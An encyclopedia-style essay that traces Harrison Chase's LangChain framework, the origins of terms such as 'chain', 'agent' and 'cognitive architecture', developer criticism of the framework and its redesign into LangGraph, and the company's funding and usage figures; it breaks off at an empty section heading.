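# Harrison Chase's influence on LLM application development and the vocabulary of AI agents

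## The release of LangChain and the spread of "chains", October 2022 to mid-2023

Software engineer Harrison Chase created LangChain, an open-source toolkit for building applications on large language models, and runs the company that grew out of it. He released the toolkit in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Within a year, it had become a common starting point for programmers building on language models. Several terms these programmers use, including "chain", "cognitive architecture" and "ambient agent", are associated with him.

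An earlier dated use disproves a claim that someone coined a word in a given sense. Whether someone popularised the word is harder to settle, because that requires evidence that people with no stake in Chase's company adopted it, and some sign of where they got it. "Chain" is the earliest of the terms, and the dates show that Chase did not coin it.

### What developers had to work with

A large language model (LLM) is trained on text and produces text in response to an input, called the prompt. In 2022 OpenAI offered outside programmers a completion interface to its GPT-3 models. A program sent a string of text and got back a likely continuation. The interface had no built-in way to represent a conversation, so to build a chatbot, a programmer had to put the whole exchange so far into one string, label the speakers, and ask the model to continue it, then repeat this at every turn. OpenAI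 opened a chat interface to developers only in March 2023, according to *The Point of LangChain* (2023), a Latent Space podcast interview with Chase.

A model on its own also had no access to a company's private files and could only produce text. Developers addressed the first problem with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the program finds relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. They addressed the second with tools, which are functions, such as a web search or a calculator, that the application runs for the model. The model writes a line that names the tool and the input, and the application reads that line, runs the function, and adds the result to the next prompt.

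Chase came to LLM applications through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). He had studied statistics and computer science at Harvard, and in 2022 he was a machine learning engineer at Robust Intelligence, a company that tested other people's models. At a company hackathon, he and three colleagues built a bot that answered questions using the company's Notion pages and Slack messages.

### A side project from the meetups

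In August and September 2022, Chase knew he would leave his job and was going to meetups to work out what to do next. The few people there who were building on language models kept writing the same pieces of code, he told Latent Space, and he thought it would make "a cool side project" to factor the common parts out into a library. Most of them were founders working on things like question answering over databases, and he couldn't see their code, so he drew his examples from open-source projects and academic papers. This explains why the first release looks like an odd assortment.

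The first commit was little more than a wrapper around Python's own string formatting. About a week later, on 24 October 2022, Chase announced the package on Twitter. In *Reflections on Three Years of Building LangChain* (2025), Chase put its length at 800 lines, with a question mark. He remembers three ready-made modules in the initial release:

- NatBot drove a web browser. It came from a project by Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub. Willison (2022), in *nat/natbot*, described that project on 30 September as an "extremely devious hack": it opened a browser, passed a text representation of the page to GPT-3, and let the user steer by chatting.
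- LLM Math dealt with GPT-3's poor arithmetic by having the model write a small program, which the package then ran. The demonstration question was how many integers from 0 to 99 are divisible by 8. (Thirteen.)
- Self-Ask came from a research paper. The model breaks a question into follow-up questions, and a search engine answers each one.

The memory is slightly wrong. The package page for version 0.0.1, LangChain's *Building applications with LLMs through composability*, lists only Self-Ask and LLM Math. NatBot appears in the installation notes on LangChain's page for version 0.0.2. Both pages include the same credit to "a few projects seen on Twitter" and to an attempt to recreate them.

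The unifying idea was composability. In a funding announcement the following April, LangChain (2023) quoted Chase's launch thread: "The real power comes when you are able to combine [LLMs] with other things." The package would supply the pieces and "a flexible interface for combining pieces into a single comprehensive 'chain'". Programmers call this kind of library a framework because it provides ready-made parts and a prescribed way of joining them.

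### One chain, step by step

Suppose a company wants to let its staff ask questions about the employee handbook, and someone types, "My partner is due in May, how long can I take off?" A simple chain handles the question like this.

1. The program drops the question into a template, a stock prompt with a gap in it, that tells the model to turn the question into search terms. The first model call returns something like "parental leave length partner".
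2. Ordinary code runs those terms through a search index of the handbook and keeps the three closest passages. This step involves no model.
3. The program fills a second template with the three passages and the original question, plus an instruction to answer only from the passages. The second model call writes the reply.

The programmer has fixed the number of calls, their order, the wording of both templates and the number of passages. Only the text passed through the program changes from one question to the next. This makes the program cheap to run and easy to follow, but it also causes predictable failures. If the employee types "hello", the program still searches the handbook. If the first call picks poor search terms, the second call answers from irrelevant passages, because the program has no step for searching again.

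Chase's example of the alternative involves a database. In a fixed chain, the model writes a query in the database language SQL, the program runs it, and the model summarises the result. The query may contain a syntax error, return an absurd result, or be unnecessary in the first place. LangChain's SQL agent has the same operations available as tools, but the model chooses each one after seeing the result of the last. It can read an error message and rewrite the query. It can also keep repeating steps without making progress and run up a bill, so Chase told Latent Space that most people should start with a chain and add model-directed steps only where the chain kept failing.

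LangChain's revised project description of 23 November 2022, written before ChatGPT was released, already distinguished chains from agents. It described chains as combining tools "in a deterministic manner", while some applications need "an unknown chain that depends on the user input", with an agent choosing the tools and their order. "Deterministic" here refers to the order of the steps, since the text the model writes at each step can still vary. By April 2023, LangChain's funding announcement was using the term "dynamic chain" instead of "unknown chain", for a chain whose sequence of steps a language model determines "on the fly". The company's early vocabulary thus defined an agent as a special kind of chain, and several other definitions later competed with this one.

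### Where the word came from

In October 2021, a year before LangChain's launch, *AI Chains* (Wu, Terry and Cai, 2021) "introduce[d] the concept of Chaining LLM steps together", with the output of each step becoming the input to the next. Tongshuang Wu was a doctoral student at the University of Washington and an intern at Google, where Terry and Cai worked. The paper's running example rewrites blunt feedback on a presentation. One call splits the feedback into separate problems, another suggests remedies for each, and a third combines them into a friendly paragraph. In a study with 20 participants, people got better results about 82% of the time with the chained interface than with a single prompt to the same model, and they found the system easier to understand and control. *AI Chains* traced the idea to crowdsourcing, where requesters had long divided big jobs into small ones for different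 workers.

The follow-up, *PromptChainer* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, March 2022), introduced a visual editor in which people drew chains as boxes and arrows. Some boxes called the model, some ran JavaScript, and some called outside services; the worked example, a music chatbot, queried YouTube. Chaining therefore already included combining models with "other things" seven months before Chase's thread. *PromptChainer* also described the main weakness of the handbook example, which it called cascading errors. Only three designers and one developer, all from Google, took part in the trial.

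Dohan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Language Model Cascades*, preferred another word. To them a cascade is a probabilistic program whose variables are strings sampled from a language model. If Q is a question, T an intermediate text and A the answer, a two-step program defines

p(A, T | Q) = p(T | Q) · p(A | T, Q),

and the probability of an answer is the sum of this over every possible T. Nobody can compute that sum, so in practice programs draw one T, or a few, and go on. The handbook chain draws one set of search terms and stakes everything on it. The paper, from July 2022, also covers calculators and web browsers as tools, and it uses the phrase "model chaining" for work by others.

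It is unclear whether Chase had read any of this research by October 2022. He credited Twitter projects, where the term was also circulating. Friedman's *natbot* includes "Prompt chaining" in an undated list of possible improvements. LangChain's slightly later *Glossary* has a clear link to the research. It defines prompt chaining as combining several calls "with the output of one-step being the input to the next", which is nearly identical to the wording of the *PromptChainer* abstract, and it lists that paper and *Language Model Cascades* as resources.

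Chase changed the meaning of "chain." Wu, Terry and Cai had used the word for a way to break up a task too complex for one model call. In LangChain it meant a type of software object, and the simplest, `LLMChain`, made only one model call, using one template. LangChain was also built for programmers, who could install it with a single command, while the Google researchers had designed for people who would rather not program.

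Outside researchers were writing about LangChain within months. *Iterated Decomposition* (January 2023) describes it as a library for applications "that involve chaining LMs with each other or with other experts". This is nearly the phrase in the November project description, so in this case the wording came from Chase's package. Other academics kept using the older term. *Prompt Sapper* (June 2023) presents a visual tool for building "AI chains" and a method drawn from existing work on them. Not every 2023 research paper that uses the word "chain" is therefore evidence of Chase's influence.

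### What LangChain took from ReAct and Self-Ask

Two papers from the autumn of 2022 shaped the part of the package in which the model chooses the steps. Self-Ask was part of the package from the first day. Its demonstration question was about the hometown of the reigning men's US Open champion. In October 2022, answering it took one search to find the champion (Carlos Alcaraz) and another to find his hometown (El Palmar, in Spain). The second search depended on the result of the first, so no programmer could have written it in advance.

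*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave the more general recipe, in which a model alternates between a thought, an action and an observation. The model writes a sentence of reasoning, then a command such as a Wikipedia search, and the program pastes in the result before the model writes its next thought. Formally, the paper enlarges the agent's set of actions A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. An action from L is a thought, which leaves the outside world unchanged and only adds to the context from which the model picks its next move. A few worked examples in the prompt were enough to make a model follow the pattern without retraining.

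ReAct's results on question answering were mixed. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one article, it got 27.4% exactly right, against 25.7% for acting without thoughts and 29.4% for reasoning without look-ups. On a fact-checking test, it beat reasoning alone by 60.9% to 56.3%. Its gains were larger in a text-based game and a simulated shop, where it beat methods that needed training by 34 and 10 percentage points respectively. The paper attributed 47% of the failed HotpotQA runs it examined to faulty reasoning, including runs in which the model kept repeating the same thought and action, and another 23% to searches that found nothing useful.

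LangChain added agents in November 2022, within weeks of the paper. It adopted the paper's loop and prompting pattern, and supplied the code that programmers would otherwise have had to write themselves, which read the model's command, ran the tool, fed back the result and stopped after a set number of rounds. The limit mattered because a stuck loop in an application costs money at every round.

### How the package spread

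LangChain spread in large part because it was convenient. Chase kept adding ready-made chains for RAG, database questions and data extraction that a newcomer could run in about five lines of code. In *LangChain's Second Birthday* (2024), Chase said the library took off because of this and because it helped developers keep up with new research. The same code could also run on different companies' models. The package supported three providers at the start and more than 20 by April 2023. Switching between models was not quite as simple as the interface suggested, and Chase acknowledged to Latent Space that prompts "don't really transfer" from one model to another.

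Chase was also lucky in his timing. On 23 November 2022, Samantha Whitmore, an early contributor, added a component that kept track of a conversation and fed it back to the model. ChatGPT came out a week later. For the next three months, many people wanted to build their own chatbots, but OpenAI did not yet sell access to a chat API. LangChain handled the tedious work of pasting the earlier conversation into each prompt. Latent Space calls this "a huge driver of usage".

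Outside contributors did much of the work on LangChain. By late January 2023, three months after its release, the package had reached version 0.0.67, and LangChain's *Commit Graph* shows 390 changes, many of them tiny. One contributor corrected the misspelling "therefor", another found that putting quotation marks around a passage stopped a summarising prompt from returning nothing, and others added connections to databases they used. More than 350 people had contributed by April. The project also had a Discord server, with 10,000 active members in April and 31,000 total members by September, and ran weekly webinars that drew thousands. LangChain and an outside developer, Zahid Khawaja, built a chatbot that answered questions about LangChain's documentation and also helped promote the project.

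On 31 May 2023 DeepLearning.AI, the education company of the Stanford computer scientist and well-known AI teacher Andrew Ng, released *LangChain for LLM Application Development*, a standalone short course of eight videos taught by Chase and Ng. It covered chained calls, memory, question answering over documents and agents, and introduced beginners to "chain" as an ordinary term. In *Three New Courses!*, Ng (2023) wrote that an application that prompts a model several times and passes each output to the next prompt requires a lot of "glue" code. He called the agents part "cutting-edge (and experimental)". Ng was not a LangChain employee, but DeepLearning.AI lists LangChain as its partner on the course, so his endorsement was not fully independent.

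Most accounts measure the growth in GitHub stars. Yuan's company profile *LangChain* (2025), published by a venture investor's research arm, gives 5,000 in February 2023 and 18,000 by April. LangChain itself reported over 20,000 that April, when it announced $10 million from the investment firm Benchmark. Latent Space counted over 60,000 in September. IBM's *What is LangChain?* calls LangChain the fastest-growing open-source project on GitHub as of June 2023.

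The twelvefold rise in GitHub stars over seven months is good evidence that developers had heard of LangChain and thought it worth remembering. It doesn't show how many depended on the package and how many only meant to try it. Starring a project takes one click and doesn't require installing the software, and few people remove a star when they lose interest. The count kept rising through the complaints of July 2023. The team couldn't measure use directly either, as Chase told Latent Space that it had no real telemetry on which parts people used. He also mentioned 2,000 to 3,000 open issues, with a staff of ten or eleven to deal with them. These are better evidence of use, since most people who report a bug have run the code.

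On 28 February, after talking to many founders, the developer Linus Lee (2023) wrote in *There are so many "Prompt-Ops" tools* that LangChain was the best-known tool of its kind and that none of these tools was appealing enough to adopt, "let alone pay for". Lee allowed that they might be meant for someone else, and thought most of them suited side projects and tinkerers better than teams with real users. Lee's strongest objection was that these frameworks put a chain of model calls at the centre and required the rest of the application to plug into it. Existing products are built around business logic that occasionally calls a model, so an established company would have to restructure its code to use such a framework.

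Some of Lee's other complaints fit LangChain less well. Lee disliked tools that sit between an application and the model provider, where they add delay and security risk, but LangChain was a library that ran inside the developer's own program. The wish list at the end of the note has little to do with chaining. Lee wanted reliable, easy-to-run evaluations, prompts kept under version control like other source code, and a better way to reuse pieces of prompts. Lee had found nobody who was past the basics on any of these.

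## Complaints about the framework and its redesign, July 2023 to 2026

In July 2023, nine months after LangChain launched, two posts criticizing it circulated among programmers. One was titled "LangChain is Pointless". Max Woolf, who worked on machine learning at BuzzFeed, wrote the other after trying to build a product with the framework, and published the code that failed.

### A recipe chatbot at BuzzFeed

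BuzzFeed wanted a chatbot for Tasty, its cooking brand, that could hold a conversation and suggest recipes. It planned to use standard RAG, in which a program converts each recipe and each request, such as "healthy food", into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then gives the model the recipes whose numbers are closest to the request's. LangChain was the popular choice for this, so Woolf spent a week reading its documentation. The demonstration programs ran, but they broke when Woolf adapted them to recipes, and the bot still conversed poorly after Woolf fixed the bugs. The team went back to a plain version of the ReAct loop, which immediately did better on both conversation and accuracy. Woolf considered the month spent on LangChain wasted.

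To show what had gone wrong, Woolf rebuilt a small version of the bot with 1,000 recipes. In the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation), Woolf told the model to act as a whimsical television chef, open with a food pun, and always give the recipe's ID, which the app needed to display the recipe. Woolf passed these instructions to LangChain's function for creating an agent, which dropped them without raising an error. When Woolf typed "Hi!", the bot replied "Hello! How can I assist you today?", with no pun or sign of the chef. The instructions had to go in a different parameter, which Woolf found only later, on an unrelated documentation page.

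With the chef instructions in the right place, the model greeted the user as "my culinary companion" and the program crashed. LangChain's agent code needed every reply in JSON, a strict data format, to distinguish a request for a tool from a final answer, but it relied only on a prompt instruction to get that format. When the model was told to talk like a chef, it answered in ordinary prose, which the code couldn't parse. These crashes were common enough that LangChain's documentation had a page on handling them. Without the chef instructions, the agent worked. It recommended crab dip, a chicken casserole and a microwave curry doria, but in a flat voice and without the IDs.

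Woolf also complained that a one-line translation request took about as much code in LangChain as in OpenAI's own library, with more classes to learn, and that LangChain's prompt templates duplicated Python's string formatting. Woolf argued that the many integrations with other products tied developers to LangChain's code. The broadest criticism was that LangChain's popularity had "warped the AI startup ecosystem around LangChain itself".

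Woolf had also released a competing package, simpleaichat, and denied that the post was an advertisement for it. This conflict of interest hardly affects the recipe bot example, since Woolf published notebooks that anyone could run. The charge about the ecosystem is weaker, as Woolf supported it mainly with a worry that the many beginners asking where to start would pick LangChain because of the hype.

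### Chase's first reply

Chase answered the critics on Latent Space that September. He said that for developers who only want to call a model, calling it directly is "the cleanest and simplest thing to do". LangChain, he said, was for larger applications, which needed some layers of abstraction, and one of its big benefits was a standard interface that let developers switch between models. He compared the dispute to the one over object-relational mappers, libraries that let a programmer work with a database without writing SQL. Programmers have long argued about whether that convenience is worth the loss of control, and Chase thought it was in LangChain's case.

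Chase conceded the point about simple programs. The standard interface only partly answers the complaint about lock-in, since it makes a developer less dependent on OpenAI but more dependent on LangChain. It was also little use to a bot that used one company's model. Chase said the team had revamped the documentation and was making the hidden prompts more visible and easier to customise. He didn't address the charge about the startup ecosystem.

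OpenAI had already begun to reduce the JSON problem in June 2023, when it released function calling. This used models fine-tuned to return tool requests in a set structure, so developers no longer had to rely on asking for that structure in the prompt. Chase told Latent Space that this had arrived much sooner than he expected.

Chase had launched the package on the idea of composability, so his most surprising admission was that the chains themselves "haven't actually been super actually composable". Developers could always swap one model or database for another, he said, but the existing ways of joining chains were clunky. After the July criticism, the team prioritized a new notation, the LangChain Expression Language, in which a programmer joins components with a vertical bar.

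### Octomind removes LangChain

Octomind, a company whose agents write and repair automated tests for websites, used LangChain in production for over 12 months and removed it in 2024. Octomind's *why we no longer use LangChain for building our AI agents* (2024) explains why, starting with a program that translates "hello!" into Italian.

With OpenAI's library, the programmer writes the messages as a Python list, inserts the word and the language with string formatting, and sends the list to the model. Octomind counts one class and one function call. In the LangChain version, the programmer puts the messages in a prompt template, creates an output parser to extract the text from the response, joins the template, model and parser with vertical bars, and runs the chain. This takes three classes and four function calls. The vertical bars are the syntax of the Expression Language, an improvement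 Chase had made the year before, and Octomind lists them among the new abstractions a developer has to learn.

The comparison leaves out the main benefit of the extra layers, which is that a developer can move the LangChain program to another company's model by replacing one component. The direct version may need a different library and message format. However, Octomind's LangChain listing omits the line that creates the model, so a working version would be slightly longer.

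Octomind's more serious trouble was with agents. LangChain ran the agent's loop inside a component called AgentExecutor, to which the programmer gave a model and a set of tools. Octomind wanted an agent that could start sub-agents and exchange information with them as they worked, but found that LangChain limited this. It also wanted to change an agent's tools partway through a job. An agent testing an online shop, for instance, might get the payment tool only after it has put something in the basket. This requires the surrounding program to check the agent's progress between steps, and Octomind found that LangChain offered no way to observe an agent's state from outside. It scaled back its design to fit what LangChain allowed. In a hand-written loop, the programmer can change the tools by editing a list before the next model call.

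Octomind says it now develops faster and more easily, but it gives no before-and-after measurements. It also says LangChain helped at the start, when Octomind's needs were simple, and that anyone designing such a framework in 2022 would have struggled because nobody yet knew which patterns would last.

Chase replied in the discussion of Octomind's post on Hacker News, a forum for programmers. He agreed that frameworks are useful when there are clear patterns, and that it was still very early. He wrote that the initial version of LangChain "absolutely abstracted away too much" and that the company was investing in LangGraph, a lower-level framework meant to replace AgentExecutor. LangGraph had been out for five months by then, but the post doesn't mention it.

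The developers who answered him were divided. One called LangGraph the correct way to build multi-agent systems. Another had used it for a month and found that every graph came out the same and added little to the language's own if-statements. A third had spent days trying to make LangChain work and had no goodwill left to learn new abstractions. When Chase asked what might change that, a fourth advised him to focus on letting people swap models and to avoid chaining, because the right way to chain calls differs in every application.

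### Microsoft's engineers withdraw their endorsement

In September 2024, a Microsoft team that builds LLM software with some of the company's largest customers published *Earning Agentic (and LangChain) Complexity*. Some of the team had strongly advocated LangChain in early 2023, but its members wrote that they could no longer give the framework "an unqualified endorsement". They still thought LangChain could be worth using where its benefits justified the added complexity, and they praised its support for tracing. They also noted that Chase had said on a podcast that LangChain wasn't right for every project.

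The engineers' complaint about weight was partly about the amount of third-party code LangChain required. For a typical bot that answers questions about company data, they counted 90 dependencies for the main `langchain` package and 155 for the community integrations package, which the bot needed only to connect to Microsoft's search service. These counts are somewhat inflated because the team counted the lines of a printed dependency tree, in which the same library can appear several times. A scan of the packages found no known vulnerabilities. But a security team has to keep track of each dependency, and the engineers said most Microsoft product teams avoided LangChain because of reported security issues.

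The team also complained that LangChain was unstable. It was still at version 0.2, and by convention anything may change before version 1.0. The team wrote that before the AI boom, none of its customers would have considered running such a library in production. Large breaking changes in LangChain had forced the team to do significant rework on many of its projects.

Microsoft has its own framework, Semantic Kernel, so its engineers have a conflict of interest, although these engineers had at first preferred LangChain. They also favored chains over agents, which they had found brittle and hard to debug, with wide swings in speed and accuracy. They recommended a fixed sequence of separate components that developers could test one at a time, which is close to Chase's own 2023 advice to start with a chain.

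The post also gives some support to Woolf's charge about LangChain's popularity. Customers had often chosen LangChain, or a system of several agents, before the engineers arrived and without experimenting enough to know whether they needed it. In the Hacker News thread, an intern described colleagues asking why anyone would build a RAG system without LangChain or its rival LlamaIndex, "like I was a lunatic". These accounts show social pressure to use the framework, but not that it changed which companies people founded or which products they built.

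### What the company changed

The company's first remedy was a separate product, LangSmith, a commercial platform for tracing and testing. It opened in beta in July 2023, the same month as Woolf's post. LangSmith records a trace of each run, which shows every step and the full text sent to the model after the program has filled in its templates. A trace would have shown Woolf that the chef instructions were missing, but it would not have stopped the model from answering in prose.

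LangSmith also works for applications built without LangChain. Its free tier covered one user and 5,000 traces a month in November 2026, according to Nexithon Technologies' *LangChain Raised $300M at a $3B Valuation* (2026). Developers pay for use beyond those limits. The company was therefore selling a way to inspect the workings of its own free library, though tracing is useful for any program that makes many model calls.

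LangGraph, released in January 2024, changed how developers built agents. In a LangGraph program, nodes are Python functions and edges determine which node runs next. An edge can lead back to an earlier node, so the programmer can write the agent's loop explicitly instead of leaving it to AgentExecutor. Chase promised that the framework would add no hidden prompts.

LangGraph can also save a program's state. MoveTheNeedle.news' *LangChain raises $300m in Series C to expand its AI agent platform* (2026) gives the example of a shop that uses an agent to handle disputed deliveries:

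1. The agent looks up the order, checks the carrier's tracking data and consults the refund policy.
2. It proposes a refund. The program saves everything so far at a checkpoint and stops.
3. An employee approves the refund, perhaps the next morning, and the program resumes from the checkpoint.

Without the checkpoint, the shop would have to keep the program running overnight or repeat the earlier steps, paying for the model calls again and perhaps getting a different proposal. Developers call the pause for approval a human in the loop.

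LangGraph offered this control but was harder to learn than LangChain, as Chase acknowledged in his October 2025 retrospective. He also acknowledged that many people still wanted the easier package. The company therefore rewrote LangChain on top of LangGraph and released the result that month as version 1.0. The new version centres on a single pattern, the loop in which a model calls tools until it has finished. Developers can add what Chase calls middleware, code that runs at chosen points in the loop and can change the model's input. LangChain (2025) promised no breaking changes before version 2.0, which answers one of the Microsoft team's main objections. Moving to 1.0, however, meant what Chase called "massive breaking changes". The old library, including the chains that gave it its name, continues as a separate package called `langchain-classic`.

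Chase accepts most of the critics' case in his retrospective. He lists breaking changes, hidden prompts, package bloat, conflicting dependencies and outdated documentation as problems the team could fix. Lack of control was harder to fix. He writes that "we traded power for ease of use", and that the interfaces that helped people start got in their way when they tried to customise an application for production, which is almost exactly Octomind's complaint. Huang (2025), in *LangChain: From Agent 0-to-1 to Agentic Engineering*, written for the venture firm Sequoia, an investor in LangChain, also says the original abstractions were a convenient starting point but weren't low-level enough for the control developers later wanted.

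Some developers came to value LangChain's integrations more than its agents. In *Thoughts on replacing langchain with native orchestration*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one contributor found OpenAI's own agent toolkit simpler in design but LangChain "extremely helpful" for connecting document sources and databases. Woolf had dismissed those integrations as fragile.

### How many people use it

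In October 2025 Chase said LangChain had 80 million downloads a month, while Huang said it had 90 million. Huang's figure was higher because it combined `langchain` and `langgraph`, according to the company's announcement. By November 2026 the company was reporting more than 350 million, but Nexithon Technologies points out that this total also includes other projects, among them Deep Agents, a newer package for long and complex tasks. The increase therefore doesn't show that use of LangChain itself has quadrupled.

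Downloads are also a poor measure of how many people use LangChain. A package index records a download each time a computer fetches the package, and many of those computers are servers that reinstall everything to test a change. A team that tests 50 changes a day can produce 1,000 downloads in a working month, however many developers it has. Installing a package that depends on LangChain also downloads LangChain, sometimes for people who don't know they are using it. Since version 1.0 runs on LangGraph, a single installation can now add to both packages' totals. Some companies keep internal copies, which hides some real users, but the overcount is probably much larger. In his retrospective, Chase mentions a community of "over a million developers", which would mean up to 80 downloads per developer per month.

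All these figures come from the company or its investors. Outsiders can more easily check the number of code contributors, because GitHub publishes it. That number rose from more than 350 in April 2023 to the 4,500 that Chase cites for the Python and JavaScript versions combined in VentureBeat's *Reduce model integration costs while scaling AI*. Contributors are a small and unusually committed group, so a survey of what developers use at work, or a count of public programs that import the package, would be better evidence of ordinary practice.

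LangChain raised $125 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion in October 2025, and $300 million at $3 billion in November 2026. According to *LangChain raises $300m at a $3bn valuation, led by CapitalG* (Dina, 2026), the latest round brought the company's total funding to $460 million, and the new money will go into LangSmith.

LangChain's valuation reflects what investors expect it to earn, and its frameworks are free. Its revenue comes from LangSmith, according to *AI agent tooling provider LangChain secures $300M investment* (Deutscher, 2026). Annualized revenue was $12 million to $16 million in June 2025, according to a TechCrunch report cited by Dataconomy, so investors that October valued the company at roughly 80 to 100 times annual sales. The company gave no revenue figure with the 2026 round.

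LangSmith's customer numbers have grown much more slowly than the company's valuation. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with LangChain* reported more than 5,000 companies using it each month when it became generally available in February 2024, and LangChain (2026) reported more than 7,000 organisations in November 2026. The two counts may use different definitions, and existing customers may be using the product far more heavily, since the company said monthly trace volume rose twelvefold in the year to October 2025. But LangSmith doesn't require LangChain, so some of those customers may never have used the framework.

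## The AI Engineer Summit, "cognitive architecture" and the definition of an agent, 2023 to 2026

In June 2023, swyx, a developer who co-hosts the Latent Space podcast, published *The Rise of the AI Engineer*, which gave a job title to the programmers who would complain about LangChain the next month. The essay argues that people who build products on other companies' models are splitting off from machine learning engineers, who train models. It estimates that there were about 5,000 LLM researchers and 50 million software engineers worldwide, so most of the building would fall to people who had never trained a model. swyx rejected "prompt engineer" as too narrow because the work involved a lot of ordinary code.

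swyx counted ten machine learning engineer vacancies on the job site Indeed for every AI engineer vacancy, so some employers were already using the title, and swyx presented the essay as drawing attention to a trend. Willison (2023), in *Open questions for AI engineering*, nevertheless credited swyx with introducing the term for the discipline of building applications on the new models.

The essay described LangChain as one of the first and most popular tools of the new trade. swyx also cited the company, which he called a ">$200m behemoth", as evidence that human-written code around a model still mattered, and mentioned a recent webinar with Chase on chains and agents. Chase's work was therefore part of the case for the profession, though he did not name it. The essay ended by announcing the AI Engineer Summit, a 500-person conference that swyx organised with Ben Dunphy. Chase spoke there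 in October 2023.

### Six levels of control

Chase (2023) opened *Building Context-Aware Reasoning Applications with LangChain and LangSmith* with ChatGPT failing to give the current weather in San Francisco. He argued that a useful assistant needs the right information and a suitable structure for acting on it. He sorted these structures by how many decisions the programmer hands to the model. He used the same slide at a TED AI event around that time.

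| Level | Who decides a step's output? | Who decides the next step? | Who decides which steps are available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Code | Code | Code |
| Single LLM call | Model, once | Code | Code |
| Chain | Model, at several steps | Code | Code |
| Router | Model | Model, with no way back | Code |
| State machine | Model | Model, with loops | Code |
| Agent | Model | Model | Model |

Suppose a customer writes to a kitchenware shop, "My blender arrived cracked and I fly on Friday. Can you get me another before then?" An ordinary program detects the word "cracked" and sends the standard reply about damaged goods. The shop controls everything the program does, but the customer doesn't find out whether a replacement can arrive before Friday.

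With a single LLM call, the model writes the reply from the customer's message and the returns policy. The shop gives up control of the wording, so the reply may say the order will arrive by Thursday when nobody has checked. In a chain, one call extracts the order number, ordinary code looks up the order and the stock, and another call writes the reply. The steps are still fixed, but the model's output now determines which record the program opens. If the first call extracts the wrong number, the reply will be based on another customer's order.

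A router lets the model choose between branches the shop has written for replacements, refunds and technical help, so the shop no longer knows which branch a given message will take. If the model picks refunds, the customer gets a refund instead of a new blender, because the program never returns to the choice. In a state machine, the model can go back and offer a refund or a similar blender when the replacement branch finds none in stock. The shop can still prevent a refund before an order check by leaving that transition out of the code. But it can't predict how many model calls the request will take, so it can't control the cost unless it sets a limit.

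At the last level, a model with no tool for checking express deliveries might write a small program to query the courier, then save it for later customers. The shop can no longer list in advance what the system may do. Chase's example was Voyager, a research agent that played Minecraft and saved working code as reusable skills.

Chase told the summit that giving a model more control isn't automatically better. He also treated the taxonomy as provisional, and the boundary of its top level later moved.

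### Chase borrows "cognitive architecture"

In November 2023 OpenAI released the Assistants API, which stored a developer's conversations and had the model choose tools in a loop until it could answer. It also released GPTs, which used the same loop and let people set up an assistant with little or no code. Three weeks later, in *OpenAI's Bet on a Cognitive Architecture*, Chase (2023) argued that companies should control the cognitive architecture of their software themselves. He used the term to mean the orchestration of an LLM application, including how the program supplies information to the model and how the application "reasons".

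Chase gave two reasons for companies to build their own cognitive architecture rather than rent it from OpenAI. Complex agents were hard to get working, so a company that managed it would have an advantage over its competitors. And for a company selling a coding or customer-support agent, the architecture was most of the product, so renting it would mean depending on OpenAI for most of what the company sold. Jeff Bezos had said that early breweries gained nothing by generating their own electricity, because it didn't make their beer taste better. Chase used the same comparison, but thought a cognitive architecture did make a company's product better.

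Most of the useful agents Chase saw didn't follow OpenAI's pattern. GPT-Researcher, which writes research reports, splits a question into sub-questions, finds and summarises links for each, and combines the summaries, without returning to an earlier step. Sweep, a coding tool, searches, plans, carries out the plan and checks the result, then makes a new plan if the check fails. Even the products that used a free loop tended to "push" information to the model. A database agent can "pull" the list of tables if the model calls the right tool. LangChain's version put the table descriptions in the prompt from the start, which removed one opportunity for error.

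Chase had a commercial interest in the conclusion, since LangChain sold help with building custom architectures and had just released an open-source imitation of the Assistants API. His examples are still evidence that the free loop wasn't reliable enough in 2023, but they are weaker evidence about whether it would become reliable later, as OpenAI was betting it would.

Chase said he had first heard the term from Flo Crivello, who created the AI assistant Lindy. *Building tools for LLM agents with Flo Crivello* (Tizkova, 2023), an interview from ten weeks before Chase's essay, supports his account. In it, Crivello says that finding the right cognitive architecture was "insanely challenging" but that Lindy wouldn't outsource it, "since we believe that's our purpose". Crivello was already using the term and making a brief version of Chase's argument about ownership.

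Chase gave a fuller definition in *What is a "cognitive architecture"?* (July 2024). He used the term to mean "how your system thinks", or the flow of code, prompts and model calls that turns user input into an action or response. He liked "cognitive" because the model reasons about what to do, and "architecture" because the rest is ordinary system design. He gave Crivello "all credit for coming up with" the term.

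### The older meaning

Several readers objected that the phrase had a long history in neuroscience and computational cognitive science. Chase kept the term but added a note at the top of the post conceding that the researchers' definition was more comprehensive than his. The note asked readers to treat the post as an attempt to relate his experience with LLM applications to that field.

The history of cognitive architectures goes back to Allen Newell, who with Herbert Simon modelled human problem solving as a set of rules, each with a condition and an action. In one of their examples, a thermostat turns on the furnace if the temperature is below 70 degrees and the furnace is off. A program with thousands of such rules needs a way to choose between them. Researchers built cognitive architectures to do this, adding memory, perception and planning modelled on those of humans. Soar, a well-known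 example, keeps its current situation in working memory and its rules, facts and past experiences in three long-term stores. In each cycle it proposes actions, ranks them and carries out the best one. It can also write new rules for itself.

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) applied this tradition to LLMs two months before Chase's first essay. Shunyu Yao had also led the work on ReAct, from which LangChain took its agent loop. The paper's framework, CoALA, describes an agent by its memory, its possible actions and how it chooses among them. Actions can be external, such as searching a website, or internal, such as reasoning and retrieving or storing a memory.

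CoALA uses a shopping assistant as one of its examples. A designer following the framework first asks what the assistant must remember, and gives it a store of products and a store of each customer's past purchases. The designer then decides that the assistant may add to the purchase history but not change the product list. Chase's six levels, by contrast, don't mention memory, and would classify the assistant only by whether the programmer or the model chooses when to consult those stores.

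The two senses also differ in scope. Soar's designers wanted a single architecture that would work across many tasks. Chase recommended a different design for each application, and under his definition even a chatbot that makes a single model call has a cognitive architecture. The readers' objection therefore concerned both credit and his use of the phrase for something much smaller. He had probably met the academic sense by then, since Sumers and colleagues thank him for feedback on their paper, which also cites LangChain as a tool for defining sequences of reasoning steps.

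### Who else used the term

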